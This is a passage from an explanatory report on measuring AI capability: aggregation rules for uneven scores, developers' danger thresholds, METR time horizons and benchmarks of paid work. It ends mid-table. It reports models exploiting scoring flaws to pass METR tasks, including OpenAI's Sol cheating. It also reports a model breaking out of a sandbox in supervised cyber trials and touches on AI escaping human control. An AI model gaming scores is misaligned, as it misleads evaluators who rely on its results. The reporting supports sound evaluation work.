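If a model must answer all four versions correctly to pass a family, and its errors are independent, that score corresponds to about 98% on single prompts. It could still look terrible when compared with people's scores. Suppose people average 99% on the exam with a standard deviation of one point. The model's z-score would be −6.6, which the jaggedness index clips to −3, the lowest value it allows. People's scores barely vary on tests that nearly everyone passes, so even a small shortfall produces a large negative z-score.

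Whether the shortfall matters depends on the work. A person who asks a chatbot to count some blocks can tolerate one mistake in fifty. An agent with the same error rate that has to get 200 steps right in a row, with no chance to check them, would succeed less than 2% of the time.

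## Combining uneven scores into one verdict

Evaluators need an aggregation rule to turn a capability profile into one number or verdict on how close a system is to AGI or superintelligence. The choice of rule can matter as much as the scores. On the same test results, OpenAI's GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by one reasonable rule and a quarter of the way there by another.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the simplest rule: they add up the points from their ten domains, which amounts to averaging ten percentages. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an excellent result in one domain can then make up for a complete failure in another. He calls this compensability and proposes a family of averages that allow progressively less of it.

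### A family of averages

For n scores sᵢ, the generalised mean is

M_p = [ (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ^p ]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another:

- At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, 50. A point is worth the same wherever the system gains it.
- At p = 0, the formula itself breaks down, but its limit is the geometric mean, √(90 × 10) = 30. Raising the 10 to 11 now helps as much as raising the 90 to 99.
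- At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, 10, and only progress in the weakest domain counts.

A system with 50 in both domains would get 50 every time, so the spread between the averages reflects how uneven a profile is.

Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean hides failures, while the minimum ignores all progress outside the weakest domain. Instead of choosing one exponent, he calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

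AGI_AUC = ½ · ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp

AUC stands for "area under the curve", because this is the area under a graph of M_p against p, divided by the graph's width.

Because no domain can score above 100, each of these averages can reach 100 only if every domain does, whatever the exponent. The simple total is therefore as strict as the minimum in determining whether a system has reached AGI, and the two differ only in measuring how far it still has to go. This is no longer true if scores have no upper limit, as a measure of superintelligence would require. A system that scored 1,000 in mathematics and 0 in nine other domains would then have an arithmetic mean of 100.

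### What a single zero does

Fourati applied his measure to the domain scores of two older models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). GPT-5's scores, in the order of the domain table in the previous section, were 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 50%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%, for a mean of 58%. The 0% is for long-term memory storage. The table gives 40% instead of 50% for working memory, and so 57% overall, because it follows a later version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.

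In the table below, the GPT-4 and GPT-5 columns give Fourati's results, with the minimum added. The last two columns repeat the GPT-5 calculation with a different score for memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with storage at 1% | GPT-5 with storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 | 58 | 61 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 9 | 50 |
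| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Fourati's average over rules | 7 | 24 | 36 | 55 |

Strictly, GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a floor of one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. As fractions, GPT-5's other nine scores multiply to 0.009072. Multiplying that by 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. With a floor of 1% instead, the same steps give 0.394, or 39%. (Even the millionth is ambiguous. Fourati's main formula puts scores on a scale of 0 to 100, where this floor would give 10%. His 16% requires a scale of 0 to 1.)

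The published scores give no reason to prefer one floor over the other. They are in whole points, each worth a tenth of a domain, so a true ability of 1% and one of a millionth would both appear as 0. The stricter measure therefore depends heavily on a constant that nobody has measured. Averaging over many exponents reduces this dependence, but a floor of 1% still raises the averaged score from 24% to 36%.

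The last column shows a hypothetical successor, labeled "GPT-6?" by Fourati, that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. This change adds three points to the arithmetic mean but 31 to his averaged score, far more than the 17 points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. Such a large gain would fairly reflect memory's importance if poor memory really held back everything else, but much of it comes from setting the floor at one millionth. With a floor of 1%, the same improvement adds only 19 points.

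The rule for combining scores also affects how fast progress appears to be. If each measure kept rising linearly, the arithmetic mean would reach 100% about 1.4 times the GPT-4 to GPT-5 interval after GPT-5, and Fourati's measure would take about 4.5 times that interval. There is no particular reason to expect linear growth, but any forecast extrapolated from a combined score depends partly on the rule used to calculate it.

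Fourati regards even 24% as an upper bound, because each domain score is itself an average. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with 50% for induction and 0% for adaptation. A weighted geometric mean of those five scores is 19%.

This argument goes too far. The more finely evaluators divide an ability, the more likely they are to find a zero somewhere, even in people. Suppose a tone-deaf adult scores 0 for musical judgment and full marks for the other four hearing abilities. The weighted arithmetic mean is 90%, but the weighted geometric mean with Fourati's floor is 25%, which is too low for someone who follows speech perfectly well.

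### How the rule can reverse a ranking

The aggregation rule can also decide which of two models is ahead. Fourati lists results on 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%), but Claude has a higher geometric mean (42% to 40%) and harmonic mean (17% to 11%). Claude's lead in the geometric mean comes mainly from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where Claude scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. The harmonic mean is so sensitive to very low scores that a much smaller gap contributes even more to Claude's lead there. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. The choice of rule matters less when one model is better on almost every benchmark, as with Gemini 3 Pro, which was ahead of both models under every rule Fourati tried.

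Strict averages are also hard to interpret when the scores are raw benchmark results. The MathArena Apex results sharply lower both models' harmonic means, but most educated adults would probably solve none of those problems. In a geometric or harmonic mean, a low score on an extremely hard test counts the same as lacking a basic ability, so these means make sense only if every score is relative to the same human standard.

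Fourati supports his measure by noting that its scores are close to some benchmark results. He compares GPT-5's 24% on his measure with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning, where one version scored about 18% and another about 10%. He also compares GPT-4's 7% with its 6% on a hard language benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. In his own table, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 94% on AIME, so anyone free to choose the benchmark could easily find a match for almost any number.

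### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The dispute over exponents is about how abilities combine when a system does something useful. The case for a lenient average is that developers can often build around a weakness. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up on the web or in a database, and a long context window can stand in for memory of earlier work. If the result is just as good, it seems odd to give the system a lower score for how it got there.

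Hendrycks and colleagues respond that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Search can retrieve facts from a database, but it doesn't give a model a lasting, updatable memory of its own experience. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A system with a 90% score overall and 0% for memory storage would, they say, suffer from a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They accept that their own total could mislead here, and recommend publishing the profile with it. (They also concede that equal weights for the ten domains are only one of many reasonable choices.)

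Fourati adds evidence from psychology that limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back a person's reasoning and learning, but AI systems may not work the same way. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the strictest version of the view, that a system's weakest ability limits everything it does. It got full marks in mathematics despite a zero for memory storage and at best half marks for working memory.

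The answer probably depends on the task. A mathematics exam provides everything the solver needs on the page, so memory of last week is irrelevant, but looking after a client for a year depends on remembering earlier work. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a system manages nine of them 90% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. If every step is essential and the failures are independent, the system completes the whole job about 4% of the time (0.9⁹ × 0.1). If a tool can take over the tenth step without errors, the figure rises to about 39%. The system's profile is the same in both cases and only the workaround differs, so no single exponent can be right for all work. The same reasoning applies to AI research, where one slow stage can hold up the rest.

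Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may complement human workers, who keep the parts of a job that the AI does badly. Smoother systems might have little effect on employment until they become cheap enough, and then replace people quickly and on a large scale. This hypothesis gives a practical reason to care about a system's weakest abilities, since they may determine whether it still needs a human partner.

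### All domains, most domains or any domain

Many definitions don't average scores at all. They set a threshold and ask how many domains must pass it, and the usual answers are all of them, most of them, or any one of them. If evaluators sort a system's scores from lowest to highest, an "all" rule depends on the lowest score, a "most" rule on the middle of the list, and an "any" rule on the highest. (The generalised mean covers both ends of this list, since it approaches the maximum as p grows towards infinity.)

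Morris and colleagues use an "all" rule when they describe AGI as the floor of a system's general capabilities, with spikes above it. They expect a system with a very low floor to have limited effects on society, even if it has great strengths, because most consequential work needs at least some memory and planning. Definitions of superintelligence also tend to use an "all" rule. The wording "virtually all domains" is slightly looser because it allows a few failures, so the verdict depends on a score a little above the lowest.

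Economic definitions usually use "most" as the threshold. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Evaluators must then decide how to weight different kinds of work, since counting tasks could give a different answer from counting hours or wages. A system could also meet this definition while failing at nearly half of all valuable work.

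Some economic definitions don't use a "most" rule. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. An AI system could meet the profit target through one very lucrative skill.

Adding domains to the list makes an "all" rule harder to satisfy and an "any" rule easier. Two groups could therefore agree on every score and threshold they share and still reach different verdicts because one of them tested more abilities.

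### Developers' danger thresholds

AI developers use an "any" rule to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks set a capability threshold for each of several dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and reaching one threshold is enough. Averaging the scores would make little sense for this purpose, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it does poorly on unrelated tasks, such as reading maps.

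Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level.

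OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes trials on real software, which provided the most direct evidence. Experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found afterward that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

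Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 assisting agents. Even with a yes-or-no rule, evaluators have to judge what counts as "many" systems and which test conditions to trust.

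Astra's results were very uneven across dangers. In one biology test, it had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. Its error score was 13.13, while OpenAI's tentative sign of Critical ability was a score of 9.40 or lower. On an older test of designing DNA sequences, it beat a standard design method 11% of the time, far short of the 90% threshold. Neither result could offset the cyber finding. OpenAI tightened the security of the model's files, monitored its use of tools, and restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

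Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to the reference page *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also found that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research and not close to replacing the company's researchers. Treating the model as CB-1 was enough on its own to keep a higher tier of protections in place.

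The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test results. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change in how Anthropic describes its CB-2 threshold. The earlier description focused on helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly help a moderately resourced team a great deal without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

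Crossing a danger threshold also depends on a system's weaker abilities. Morris and colleagues note that catastrophic actions rarely depend on a single narrow skill, because they combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. Astra's browser attack required it to find flaws, write working code and stay on course for more than a day, and a serious weakness in any of these would have stopped it. So although developers apply an "any" rule across dangers, something like an "all" rule applies to the skills each danger requires. This is why Morris and colleagues think new dangerous spikes become more likely as a system's weakest abilities improve.

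Weaknesses outside the dangerous skill can raise or lower the risk. A system that is superhuman in one field but lacks common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the harm. But a system with uneven abilities may also need human help with any plan that spans several fields, which would make it less likely to escape human control.

### One profile under three rules

The following profile is invented. For each ability, it gives a system's percentile among adults who have the relevant skill and the share of economically valuable work that mainly depends on that ability.

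| Ability | Percentile | Share of work |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computer security | 99 | 15% |
| Mathematics and data analysis | 97 | 10% |
| Writing and documents | 85 | 25% |
| Biology and chemistry | 60 | 5% |
| Visual reasoning | 55 | 15% |
| Learning on the job over weeks | 10 | 30% |

Suppose the "all" rule defines AGI as reaching at least the 50th percentile in every ability. The system is not AGI under this rule because it scores only 10 for learning on the job. Under a "most" rule with the same threshold, it is AGI because it passes in five of the six abilities, which cover 70% of the work. Suppose also that the danger threshold is the 99th percentile in either security or biology, although real thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than on percentiles. The system reaches this threshold in security, so its developer must add safeguards.

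Each verdict also responds to different changes. If learning on the job rose from 10 to 60, the "all" verdict would flip and the other two would stay the same. If security fell from 99 to 95, only the danger verdict would change.

Even the "most" verdict, which looks the safest of the three, assumes that each kind of work needs only one ability. Suppose a third of the work in the other five rows also requires learning over several weeks. The system could then do only about 47% of all the work, so it would fail the "most" rule too, even though its scores are the same.

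## The length of tasks a system can complete

Tests of short questions reveal little about work that takes weeks, where the system in that example falls short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task a system can complete. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs, and calls the result a time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, discusses the claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks of that length.

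A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR wants tasks that can't be split this way, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new faults.

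### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that the original suite combined three sets of software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. Speeding up a Python program by moving work to a graphics processor, for instance, takes a specialist about eight hours. To measure these times, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

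A model then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). Software marks most attempts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, and METR adjusts h and β to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten has the same effect on the exponent as going from five hours to ten.

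Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

log₂ t_q = log₂ h − ln(q / (1 − q)) / β

On the original suite, METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, a gap of 3.42 doublings. For q = 0.8, the term ln(q / (1 − q)) is 1.39, so β is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. The same curve then fixes every other horizon:

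| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

There is little reason to believe the last row, which implies that Opus 4.5 was 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person seven seconds or less. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the 50% and 80% horizons determine the rest of the curve, regardless of how the model performs on seven-second tasks. Faulty tasks also matter far more at 99% reliability. If correct answers were marked wrong on 1% of the short tasks, even a flawless model would score only 99%.

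METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to measure reliably how long people take on very short tasks. But it expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been much the same.

### What the slope reveals about unevenness

Measured success curves slope gently because some long tasks are easy for models and some short ones are hard. If length alone determined success, a model would pass every task shorter than its horizon and fail every longer one, and β would be very large. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate at that length therefore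 depended on which tasks METR had chosen as well as on luck in each attempt.

A gentle slope suggests jaggedness, though errors in the human times also flatten the curve. A gentle slope also makes progress look different at different success rates. The forum commenter tdko gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which came out a few months later, the 50% horizon more than doubled but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes.

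The two fitted curves cross at a success rate of about 82%, and above that GPT-5 has the longer horizon (29 seconds at 99%, compared with 7 for Opus 4.5). The curves are unreliable that far from 50%, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 was more dependable. But both published horizons are worth checking, because someone who can't accept one failure in five would have gained much less from the newer Opus 4.5 than its 50% horizon suggests.

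The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was close to linear over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do two-minute tasks can therefore do many half-hour ones, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

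### How fast horizons have grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% horizons for several models on METR's chart, starting with about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The final row below comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises a report in The Decoder.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
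| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added to METR's chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon is 3 hours here but 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR changed the tasks. In January 2026, it introduced a second suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. A model's horizon therefore depends on the suite used to measure it. In March 2026, METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

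Estimates of the growth rate differ mainly because they cover different periods. The first three rows below come from METR's announcement of the January suite (METR, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to The Information.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
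| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Recent models, as reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

People often quote a doubling time of about four months, which is between the figures in the second and fourth rows and means that task length grows about eightfold a year. METR's original paper already suggested that growth might have sped up to this rate in 2024.

The evidence for acceleration is that measured growth is faster when the period starts later. A single straight line on a logarithmic chart also fitted slightly worse than before when METR combined its January results with the older estimates for early models. But a short period contains few models, and the latest ones, which strongly influence the slope, have the least certain horizons. Lee points out that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration around Opus 4.6 was real or a statistical artefact. METR also calculated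 the 89-day doubling time before the March correction, and lower horizons for recent models would make it somewhat longer.

Errors in the human times matter much less for the growth rate than for the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed a lot. If METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling every four months, that is about five months of progress.

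These errors can go in either direction. METR counts only successful attempts, which leaves out people who struggled with a task and gave up. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its timings are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the doubling time too. Suppose METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks. They would finish faster than typical professionals, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate both the length of tasks the newest models can complete and how fast that length is growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

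### The ceiling of the test

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the January suite, so few were left to set an upper limit on its ability. Its 12-hour horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the suite, which it had introduced only at the end of January, as nearly saturated.

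Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what the task suite can measure. Its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours falls entirely within that of Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from these results how far apart the two models are. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, and METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions about scoring can greatly change the result. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR uses software and human reviewers to find these attempts. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

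Counting every attempt in which Sol cheated as a failure gives the lowest estimate. This is the natural choice for measuring honest work, but it may be too harsh, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone what Sol would have achieved without cheating, and METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

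On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

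That would be a plausible next point in the series. If Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February and Astra was at 40 hours when it came out in September, horizons doubled about every four months. The agreement is only rough, because the two results come from different suites and the first could be off by a factor of several. Timing a one-month task the way METR times short ones would also require several professionals to spend a month each on it, so estimates are likely to replace measured human times as tasks get longer.

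### Horizons in other domains

METR's suites consist mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, areas where models are strong. In 2025 METR checked how far the results carried over to other work, using nine benchmarks that came with human completion times or allowed researchers to estimate them. The areas covered included mathematics contests, science questions, video understanding, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen.

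Horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions were roughly an hour or more, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Growth varied less than the horizons did. METR describes the trends in other domains as similarly exponential, although self-driving improved more slowly than most. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

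Epoch AI gives an example from the same period in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems scored a little over 40%, even though their time horizons on software tasks were already measured in hours. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. These scores are old, and the gap in computer use may have narrowed since.

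Equal growth rates wouldn't make a system's abilities more even. Suppose its horizon is 200 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. Computer use would reach today's software horizon after 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years, but the software horizon would still be 100 times longer than the computer-use horizon. The gap closes only if the weaker domain grows faster. Until then, the system may fail at a job that requires both skills because it can't complete a computer-use step, such as filling in a form on screen.

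The UK government's AI Security Institute measures a separate horizon for cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute put the doubling time at about eight months. By May 2026, newer models were ahead of its earlier trend.

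The institute's results are a useful second measurement from a different organisation using its own tasks. But cybersecurity is close to programming, and METR's suite already includes some cybersecurity tasks. Rising horizons in both fields are much weaker evidence of progress in law or laboratory work than a rising horizon in either field is of progress in the other.

### From software tasks to other work

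Even for software, a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people whose times it uses to calculate the horizon start with little background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the codebase, the customers and recent decisions might do the same work much faster, or do work in a day that a newcomer couldn't.

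In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to provide much evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites differences from real work that METR itself lists. Software scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few have penalties for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed on the tasks were a small, biased sample of its peers.

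His complaint about the human times is the weaker of the two. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that even large errors in those times would leave the growth rate mostly intact, unless the errors varied with task length. The artificial tasks are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to extend the results to other work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents' performance also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a team.

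But Witkin goes too far when he says it's hard to explain what of substance we learn from the benchmark. In 2023, models failed at almost every task that takes a person more than a few minutes. Today's models finish many programming tasks that take a professional most of a day. This is a large change in what AI can do, even if the exact horizon is uncertain. It is much better evidence for further progress on tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks than for progress in management or research strategy.

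One reason to expect that difference is that software can check the answers to METR's tasks, as it can for the problems that suit reinforcement learning. The suite therefore mostly samples the kind of work on which models improve fastest. The November update partly addresses this with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

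The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its difficulty when the task depends on judgment. A person might need only a few minutes to notice that a proposed evaluation measures the wrong thing, and extra time wouldn't help someone who couldn't see it. A model can therefore have a horizon of a week in programming and still lack a judgment that an expert makes in minutes, and the long horizon isn't evidence against such a gap.

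The human standard also limits what a horizon can show about superintelligence. METR's times come from competent professionals, whereas most definitions of superintelligence require a system to greatly exceed the best people. A system with a one-month horizon at 50% would fail half of the month-long tasks that these professionals complete. A longer horizon would show that the system could handle longer projects, but not that it did them better than the best specialists. METR also has no human time to assign to a task that nobody has completed.

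How well software horizons predict performance inside companies is disputed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that such data imply far shorter horizons than METR's trend predicts.

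## Tests on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks, and much paid work has neither. Some researchers therefore build tests from work that people were paid to do, and ask people to judge the results. Evidence also comes from records of AI companies' staff delegating work to AI agents. Both are closer to real work than an exam, but the results still depend on whose work is sampled and what counts as success.

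### Two samples of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*). The researchers chose occupations with high total wages that consist mainly of work on a computer, such as accounting, law and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Tasks come with the files a professional would have and require a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Each task took people about seven hours on average.

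Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, and GPT-5 had 38.8%. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is as good as the professionals, because it could get that score by tying half the comparisons and losing the rest. Judging is also noisy, since two experts who looked at the same pair agreed only about 71% of the time.

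The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 complete freelance projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each has the client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The projects include architectural plans, product animations, video games and audio editing. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. The index excludes projects that required working with the client or in a team.

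Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent at launch, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts, or a building that changed shape from one image to the next.

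### Why the scores are so far apart

So in the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in almost two fifths of comparisons on one test of paid work, and in fewer than one in fifty projects on the other. (Both sets of launch results are now about a year old, and models have improved a lot since.)

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval includes many documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. The index's projects are also bigger, and one bad part can ruin the whole project. Suppose a project consisted of four pieces, each about as hard for GPT-5 as a GDPval task. If every piece had to be good enough and the failures were independent, the model would complete about 2% of such projects (0.388⁴). Nobody has shown that freelance projects break down this way, but the example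 shows how two very different scores can be consistent.

A more recent pair of tests has the same problem. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, a software vendor's blog post, lists 58.6% for Claude Opus 5 on a test of financial analysts' tasks and 6.7% on a test of legal work. The legal test gives a point only if every document in a workflow passes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher on both, with 61.4% and 10.0%. The tests therefore rank the two models in the same order, but they lead to very different estimates of how much professional work AI can do.

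### When a user's work differs from the benchmark's

Even a benchmark made entirely of real work can mislead an organisation whose own work is different. A benchmark scores a system on one mix of tasks, and because the system's ability is uneven, a different mix gives a different result. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) builds an economic model of this difference and shows that it is predictable rather than noise. A system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses it for most are the ones it handles worst.

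A little algebra makes the condition more precise. Suppose a system fails on a share fᵢ of tasks of type i. If that type makes up a share bᵢ of the benchmark and uᵢ of a user's work, then

user's failure rate − benchmark failure rate = Σᵢ (uᵢ − bᵢ) · fᵢ

"Most-used" therefore has to mean that a type of task makes up a larger share of the user's work than of the benchmark. A user who spends half their time on the system's worst type of task would still get better results than the system gets on the benchmark if that type made up most of the benchmark.

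OpenAI's internal success rates for its agents are convenient numbers for an example. The agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Imagine a benchmark with equal shares of the three, and two researchers who use the same agent:

| | Monitoring | Launching | Serving code | Overall success |
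|---|---|---|---|---|
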